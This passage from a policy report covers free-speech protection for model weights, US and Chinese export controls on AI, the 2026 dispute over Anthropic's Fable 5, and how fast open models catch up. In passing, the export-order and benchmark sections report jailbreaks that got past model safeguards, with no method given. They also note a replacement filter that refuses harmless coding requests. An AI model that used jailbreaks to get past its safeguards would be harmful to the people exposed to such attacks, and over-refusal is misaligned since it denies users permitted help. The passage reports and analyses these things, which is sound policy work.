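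| Does the First Amendment cover it? | Almost certainly | Very likely, if the developer publishes it for others to read | Probably not in most cases |

The paper is the easy case because it would be speech under any of the four decisions, and no court supported the State Department's treatment of Bernstein's paper.

Training code looks much like Snuffle. Andrej Karpathy, for example, wrote nanochat partly to teach people how chatbots work. The free-speech argument is weaker for code that a company supplies only as a working tool, without expecting customers to read it. And if the First Amendment covers publishing the code, it doesn't necessarily cover running it. A limit on very large training runs would leave everyone free to print and discuss the program.

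Weights do badly on the first factor and not much better on the others. They would do best in research. If a university group publishes a small model so that others can check the claims in its paper, and the people who download it examine its internal workings, the group is using the weights for peer review, much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code. A company that supplies the same file to run a customer-service chatbot is not using it that way. But a developer that posts weights on a public website reaches both kinds of user with a single upload, and the Third Circuit gave no guidance on how to weigh one use against the other.

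A release of model weights usually also includes material such as a technical report, instructions and the code for running the model. A law that restricted the whole release would cover a good deal of ordinary speech along with the weights.

### Whether weights express anything

In April 2024, Rozenshtein made the fullest case against a right to publish weights. He was answering a letter from CDT, the software organisation Mozilla and others warning the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment.

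He starts from an objection that the law professor Orin Kerr raised against *Junger* soon after the decision. Suppose someone who has designed a new padlock wants to explain how it works. The clearest way is to hand over a padlock and let the other person take it apart. By the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the padlock would be speech because it is a means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. Kerr pointed out that the same is true of everything, including bank robbery, which is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank.

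If conveying information about itself isn't enough to make code speech, a court needs some other way to tell speech from conduct. Rozenshtein proposes asking whether the code's expressive role outweighs its functional one. He admits this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but he puts weights well towards the functional end. People use them to make a computer produce answers, and rarely to communicate with each other. Even a skilled engineer can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with a computer.

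Kerr's padlock example is a strong objection to *Junger*, where the mere possibility of expression was enough. It is a weaker objection to *Bernstein*, because the judges had evidence that cryptographers actually communicated in source code. A developer could answer Kerr by showing that researchers routinely communicate by exchanging weights.

Two later papers reach Rozenshtein's conclusion. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue that weights are mostly functional and that sharing them is conduct. They accept that people may have a right to receive a model's answers, but say this right doesn't extend to the machinery that produces them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not weights. They favour requiring government approval for releases, but overstate how much *Bernstein* supports this when they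 write that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected.

CDT takes the opposite view in its own comments. It concedes that weights aren't code and that people can't read them directly, which may matter because the courts in the earlier cases cared about human readers. But it describes weights as a mathematical reflection of a huge amount of human language. A person who "reads" them with the right software can get an enormous range of text from them. CDT concludes that weights are "not only expressive but uniquely so".

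In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, develops this into a legal argument. Paradis argues that the training text is speech and that choosing it is an editorial judgement, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expression, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis concludes that language models are speech too, and that laws targeting them should face strict scrutiny, but makes no such claim for models of protein folding or the game of Go.

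This almost reverses the position of Rozenshtein, who thinks source code has a better claim to protection than weights because people can read it. Paradis thinks weights have the better claim, because algorithms are usually instructions for doing something, while weights are a record of what people have said. He dismisses the objection that nobody can read weights, because nobody can read the etched surface of a CD either, and a music recording is plainly speech.

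The CD is a poor comparison in one respect, because a CD player recovers the song that the musicians recorded, whereas a model produces new text that depends on the user's question. Paradis acknowledges this difference but says it has no importance under existing law. He wrote that before the Third Circuit's ruling, which gives the difference some importance by requiring judges there to ask what a file communicates and how people use it. His point about editorial judgement is harder to answer. Developers do make deliberate choices about what a model will say, and a law that dictated those choices would look much like censorship. But a law that stopped a developer from uploading a file because the model can break into computers would be aimed at that capability rather than at those choices.

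Rozenshtein also considers the argument that weights are scientific data, like raw seismograph readings. Most people can't interpret those readings, but a ban on publishing them would surely raise free-speech concerns. He replies that scientists publish readings to describe the world, while developers publish weights mainly so that others can run them. His reply seems right for a commercial chatbot, but less so for a model built to study language or the climate.

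The argument from users' rights doesn't depend on whether weights express anything. Americans have a right to receive information as well as to give it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda to them. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that this right covers the answers of AI models. He adds that the government can't avoid it by pressuring the supplier, because the Court held in 1959 that a burden on booksellers also burdens the reading public.

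Barthold is writing about AI models' answers rather than their weights, and he accepts that states can regulate matters such as an AI company's cybersecurity. His argument could still extend to weights, since people need them to run an open-weight model. Rozenshtein partly concedes this. He writes that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game just because the object code on the disc isn't speech, and that a limit on sharing weights might likewise violate users' rights. But he argues that most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud, so they don't need the weights.

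That reply doesn't settle coverage. A ban on one newspaper would restrict speech even if readers could buy another. Some users also choose open-weight models because no company can see their questions or withdraw the service, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 export order. The availability of other models matters more to how heavily the restriction burdens speech, and so to whether a court would uphold it.

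### What the government would have to show

Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model that scored above a set level on hacking tests. If the First Amendment covered weights, the government would have to justify the law, and the outcome would depend heavily on which legal standard the court applied.

A restriction on publishing weights would have a reasonable chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny, because preventing attacks on computer systems is an important aim and is unrelated to the opinions a model expresses. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fit that aim fairly closely, and better than a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which would catch large harmless models and miss smaller dangerous ones.

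The government would also need evidence. In a passage that CDT quotes, the judges in *Junger* said that the harms must be real rather than conjectural, and that the regulation must reduce them "in a direct and material way". This requirement makes an old argument from the crypto wars relevant to the constitutional test. If anyone can already download an equally capable Chinese model, banning the American one may do little to reduce the danger. CDT made a similar point in 2024 by listing open-weight models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates that American controls wouldn't reach. *Corley* suggests that courts can uphold a restriction despite this objection, since the court there upheld the order against the magazine even though copies of DeCSS were already all over the internet.

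Strict scrutiny would be much harder to satisfy. The government would have to show that less restrictive measures, such as delaying a release while software companies fixed the flaws a model had found, would not work. It could still win, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on training terrorist groups and upheld the ban.

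The licence requirement would also raise a problem as a prior restraint. CDT expects courts to view any such requirement with deep scepticism. Mark and Scher are more optimistic, because they distinguish an outright ban on publishing information from an approval process run by an agency. An outright ban, in which they include the classification of AI research, is presumptively unconstitutional, and the government can justify it only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An approval process can survive if it has proper safeguards. The two sides disagree more about how likely an approval process is to survive in court than about how to design one, since CDT's list of safeguards would also make the process easier to defend.

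If the First Amendment did not cover weights, the government would need only a rational basis for the law, which is usually easy to show. An agency would still need the power to run an approval scheme, and Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to grant it through new legislation, because courts are reluctant to find such sweeping powers in older laws. The agency might also owe developers a fair procedure, depending on what the law entitled them to. Papers and readable source code would keep whatever protection they have now.

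The government's motives would also matter. On Krause's reading of *Sorrell*, a state can violate the First Amendment by restricting a mere commodity if its real purpose is to suppress a message. A law against publishing the weights of "woke" models would therefore be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge even if weights themselves were not expressive. The same principle protects a company from punishment for its opinions. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, and four allied organisations relied on it to support Anthropic in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift limits on military use of its models. In March 2026 the judge issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic and wrote that the government seemed to want to make an example of the company for its public stance.

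## Export licences for encryption and for AI models

The US government restricted encryption mainly through export law, and it has begun to restrict AI models in the same way. Most goods and information can leave the country freely, but sending an item on a control list to a restricted destination requires a licence, which the issuing agency can refuse. Officials who write such rules must define the item, decide how powerful it must be to need a licence, and specify what counts as sending it abroad. They argued mostly about how powerful an encryption product could be, whereas with AI models it is often unclear whether anything has left the country.

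### The encryption rules of the 1990s

The strictest rules applied to products that kept messages secret. Milder rules covered programs that used cryptography only to check a password or verify a signature, as well as cash machines and other banking equipment. The State Department decided on all other products case by case, usually after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

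In 1992 the software industry negotiated a faster export review for mass-market programs that used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. Companies that sold worldwide then had to make either one weak product or two versions. Netscape, whose browser was the most popular of the mid-1990s, made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, using idle computers at research institutes.

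When the Commerce Department took over export licensing for commercial encryption at the end of 1996, it raised the limit on key length to 56 bits for companies that promised to add a form of key escrow within two years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that 56-bit keys gave little protection. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a key in 56 hours. The government dropped the escrow condition at the end of that year.

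| Key length | When companies could export it widely | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | From 1992, after a short review | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | From 1997 with a promise of key escrow, and from the end of 1998 without one | 9 days |
| 128 bits | From January 2000, to private customers in most countries | About 10²⁰ years |

Commerce also kept the distinction between paper and disk that Phil Karn had encountered. Under its 1996 rules, anyone could export a printed book of encryption source code, but exporting the same code in electronic form required a licence. Posting it on a website counted as an export unless the owner took steps to keep foreigners out, such as checking the address of each computer that requested the file. In 1997 PGP's developers used the exemption for print by publishing the source code of version 5.0 as a set of books. About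 70 volunteers in Europe spent more than a thousand hours scanning and correcting the pages to produce a legal international edition.

The US Commerce Department's export rules generally don't cover software or information that has been published for anyone to obtain freely. In 1996 officials made an exception for encryption software, so a programmer who gave it away to the world still needed a licence.

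The January 2000 rules loosened American export controls on encryption by letting programmers post open-source code. They also let foreign employees of American companies work on encryption in the United States without a licence. The control list still includes the 56-bit threshold. Products with stronger encryption have to qualify for an exemption, which nearly all ordinary commercial ones do.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

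In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry for AI models, 4E091, to the control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded published weights. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so that companies would not need a licence for something weaker than what anyone could download.

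The entry also affected some cloud services. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that, under the rule, officials would presume that certain computing services for Chinese developers led to an unlicensed export of 4E091 weights. A Chinese company that trained a large model on rented American machines would, after all, want to transfer the weights to China.

BIS excluded published weights from the start, whereas the encryption rules came to exempt published material only later. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the exclusion to the fact that nobody can contain a model once its weights are public. That is a good reason not to pursue weights that are already public, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to publish them. Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its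 weights to one customer in India, but not to post them for everyone. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence, so the loophole mattered mostly for developers who wanted to publish anyway.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to remove it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is therefore wrong to write that Donald Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is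 Access to Fable an Export?* is wrong to put the rescission in May 2025.

BIS had drafted a removal of the rule, which it sent to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule, since the government has five years to pursue a violation. On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule formally deleted most of the old one, including 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

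The control on weights was still law when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, although the department had promised not to use it. The control would not have stopped Anthropic's customers from using the models, which was the government's aim, because those customers never receive the weights.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking, and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting it that gets past its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that the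 hacking abilities of other companies' leading models also worried him.

On 12 June, after a day of tense calls with officials, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

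Export law defines a foreign person as a company not incorporated in the United States or, with a few exceptions, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff in California. The encryption rules of the 1990s depended on a computer's location, which a website could roughly check. Because Lutnick's order depended instead on who the user was, and Anthropic could not check that in real time, the company switched both models off that night.

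The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

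Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After more testing, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

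Anthropic's evidence is more detailed, but Anthropic also has the most to lose. The government has not published its own evidence. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Officials may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what a better jailbreak could unlock, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic's tests can't rule out that risk, because they covered only the technique Amazon found.

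Kimi K2.7's results also raise the old objection known as foreign availability. Throughout the 1990s, American software companies complained that customers could buy strong encryption from foreign competitors.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which makes sense only because the government had approved its users one organisation at a time.

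On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the conditions were that Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Access returned on 1 July.

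### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of helping military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for using the first. But the firm knew of no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

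On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the 2018 Act's consultation and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether open-weight models had the same abilities. Kessler later told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't need the same agreement between departments as individual licences do. He did not say in that answer whether the Act's separate process for emerging technologies applied.

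Both provisions also apply only when something has been exported. The regulations define an export mainly as either sending a controlled item out of the country or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Copying Mythos 5's weights to a server in Toronto would fit the first definition, and letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work directly with the weights would probably fit the second. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the lawyer receives an answer, but the weights stay where they are.

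BIS had long held that this sort of remote use was not an export. It advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over the Internet fell outside its regulations, and repeated this in 2014. In other opinions, it allowed companies to let foreign users run software on an American server if those users could not download it and received no code or controlled technology, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Three of these opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June.

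Commerce could argue that access to a model indirectly gives away technology, because a foreign laboratory could use that access for distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison works only for users inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an export. BIS's old opinions are a better answer for users abroad, such as the lawyer in Toronto.

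Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answer could itself be "technology", which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer could qualify if it contained, for example, what someone needed to build a controlled hacking tool. This might justify requiring a licence for some answers, but the argument is much harder to apply to a summary of a lease, and Lutnick's order covered both kinds of answer. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution against Fable 5's safeguards failing. Its case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

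In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items on its list. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that existing law doesn't give BIS this power. The bill is fairly weak evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

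BIS's rule of November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips in other countries. It required a licence to ship or transfer the chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to such companies. BIS could have declared that renting a chip remotely is an export, but it chose to control the movement of the chips themselves. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote use without overturning it.

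The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software because Fable 5 was so widely available. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because if using a model does not release it, selling access to hundreds of millions of people does not publish it either.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond the 2018 Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the controls a week later and Legion then dropped the case, so no judge ruled on whether remote use is an export, just as none had ruled on whether Philip Zimmermann exported PGP. One of Legion's lawyers said afterwards that every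 company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The uncertainty helps the government. On 2 June Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show officials new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the scheme. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Developers now have the same reason to be cautious that John Gilmore described for encryption exporters in 1994.

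On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company would need permission to install such a model in a data centre in Singapore, but could answer questions from Singapore on servers in China without it. Before June, BIS treated American software in much the same way.

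The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A company publishing new weights might therefore still need some kind of approval, which 4E091 never required. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

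### Key length and training compute

The 56-bit limit and the limit of 10²⁶ training operations look alike, because each reduces a complicated product to one number. But key length directly measures what the NSA cared about. Officials could work out from the number of bits roughly what it would cost to read a foreign customer's messages. (The numbers are comparable only within one type of cipher. RSA needs much longer keys for the same strength, so the current list sets its limit for RSA at 512 bits.)

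Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capability, because two developers who each use 10²⁶ operations can end up with very different models if one has better data or methods. A developer can also make a model more capable after training, for instance by letting it work longer on each answer. Compute doesn't measure safeguards either. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although Anthropic thought only one of them safe enough for the public.

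Technical progress also affects the two limits in opposite ways. Faster computers made 40-bit keys easier to break, so the encryption that companies were allowed to export became useless to their customers, and the companies pressed for a higher limit. Better training methods make the models below a compute threshold more capable. Suppose that each year, improved methods halve the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations when the AI Diffusion Rule came out would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ by December 2026, well below the limit.

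Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. So less than two years after BIS chose the 10²⁶ threshold, 4E091 would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. It is unclear from Kaplan's figures whether it would have covered Mythos 5.

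An outsider would also find a compute threshold hard to check. Anyone with a copy of Netscape's browser could find out how long its keys were, but only a model's developer knows how many operations a training run took. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. An agency would need access to the company's records or some way of measuring the computing at the data centre.

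One practical advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know in advance whether they will need a licence. A test of hacking ability has to wait until the model exists, and the result depends partly on how hard the testers try. This makes a compute threshold more useful for deciding which models officials should examine than for deciding which to ban.

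Lutnick's order named two models but set no threshold, so other developers had to guess what those models had in common with their own. A software company in 1997 could look up the 56-bit limit, even if it disliked the limit. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under a temporary entry in the control list.

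## How fast AI capabilities spread despite controls

Even a clear and lawful export control achieves little if foreign buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere, a condition export officials call foreign availability. It mattered greatly in the encryption debate because the controls' main purpose was to keep foreign messages readable to the NSA. If a bank in Frankfurt bought strong encryption from a German company instead of an American one, the NSA still couldn't read the bank's messages, and the American company had lost a sale.

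### The survey of 1999

For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues looked for encryption products from outside the United States by asking on mailing lists, searching the Web and going through buyers' guides. They found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The products were made or distributed by 512 foreign companies. At least 167 of the products used one of five ciphers that can take keys longer than 56 bits, the general limit for American exporters at the time.

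Only about a fifth of the products were strong by that measure, but a foreign buyer needed just one. The authors judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones. The authors were not neutral, since the campaign group Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the work and two of the five worked for an American security company. But they listed the products in an appendix, so anyone could check them.

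A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, was more reassuring for the government, concluding that American software still dominated world markets. But it warned that foreign products could hurt American sales even if they were less secure than advertised, because customers had no way to check.

The controls also helped create foreign competitors. Brokat, a German company that barely existed in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for Internet banking software, according to an advisory committee report reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the 1999 count arguably led to changes in the export rules. The government loosened the rules seven months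 after the count, but software companies and the courts had been pressing it to do so for years.

A foreign encryption product only had to be good enough. Nobody can search all the values of a 128-bit key, so a Frankfurt bank using a German cipher with keys that long gained no extra secrecy from a better cipher. But a better AI model is nearly always worth having, and the best models improve every few months, so a Chinese model can match last winter's leading American model and still fall well short of this summer's. The dispute over foreign availability of AI is therefore mostly about how long the lag is.

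### Release, training abroad and distillation

An AI capability can spread despite controls in four ways: a developer publishes the weights, a foreign developer trains its own model, a rival distils an existing model, or better methods make the training cheap enough for many more developers.

AI capabilities spread fastest through open release, because anyone can download the weights within hours once they are public. Most of the possible delay comes before release, while the developer holds the weights back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, withheld the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while vetted security partners evaluated it. Z.ai then released all 320 billion weights under a permissive licence. Hardware limits who can run a model of that size, but only for a while. According to Epoch AI's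 *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

Training abroad takes money, skilled people and above all chips, which the United States restricts. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. They work with much less computing power than their American rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The computing power needed to keep up is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020.

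Distillation lets a developer with few chips do better than those chips would normally allow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but can't make them equal or better. He has a commercial interest in stopping it, and a finished model's test scores don't show how much of its ability came from copying. Distillation requires a great many answers from the model being copied, so a company can slow it by capping each customer's use, closing suspicious accounts, or keeping its best model from the public.

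The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at attacking software. A plausible reason is that American models usually refuse to write attacks, so a rival training on their answers gets few examples to learn from. This explanation is still a guess, and Z.ai soon produced a model without the same weakness.

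### Cheaper methods

Better training methods are the hardest of the four to control, because a developer who uses them needs neither a copy of the weights nor access to the model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They began by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that, for models built with the same methods, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

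C = k log F + b

Here C is ability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much extra compute raises ability, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of exp(1.77), or about six, per year.

The uncertainty is large, mainly because the estimates of k come from only three families of models, all from Meta. The original LLaMA models imply a fivefold fall, Llama 2 a fourfold one and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. With statistical error, the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. The table applies the three central figures to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming constant chip prices.

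| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | $25 million | $6.3 million |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| Twentyfold | $5 million | $250,000 |

Chips also improve. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued, the cost in the sixfold case would fall to about $11 million after one year and $1.3 million after two.

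These figures cover only the final training run, and a newcomer would also have to learn the better methods, which companies often keep secret. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation, so a developer who distils could save more. Followers may also progress faster than leaders. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for about sixtyfold a year, although a commenter on the post gives several reasons to think such estimates are too high.

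The price of using a model at a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. It cites other estimates, which vary widely. In one from Epoch AI, prices fall between 10- and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another.

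The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate of the computing work needed to make a model, whereas these prices are what users pay for its answers. Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, a smaller model can now do the same job, or competition reduces profits. A government that wants to know how many organisations could build a dangerous model should look at the computing work needed for training. The price of answers matters more for estimating how many people could afford to use the model.

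### Measuring the gap

In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. Their joint assessment (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack, or exploit. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

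| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

K3 scored its 32 per cent by completing earlier stages, such as crashing the browser, but it never achieved a full exploit, which would have let it run any code on the target machine. Its one complete attack on the network still showed that an open-weight model could take over a small, badly defended system without human help, once someone had given it a way in.

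The testers called the results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability depended on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had a deliberately built attack route, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public versions keep those safeguards on, whereas K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards. For a criminal who can't get round the American safeguards, the practical gap between K3 and a public American model could therefore be much smaller than the gap in their scores.

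Within about two months, K3's zero no longer reflected what Chinese open-weight models could do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after their employer, Anthropic, announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI also tested the model's hacking ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

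Several groups have measured, in months, how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones on hacking tasks, and CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on both hacking and general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests, and Epoch AI has a similar index for general ability. Most recently, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score.

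| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
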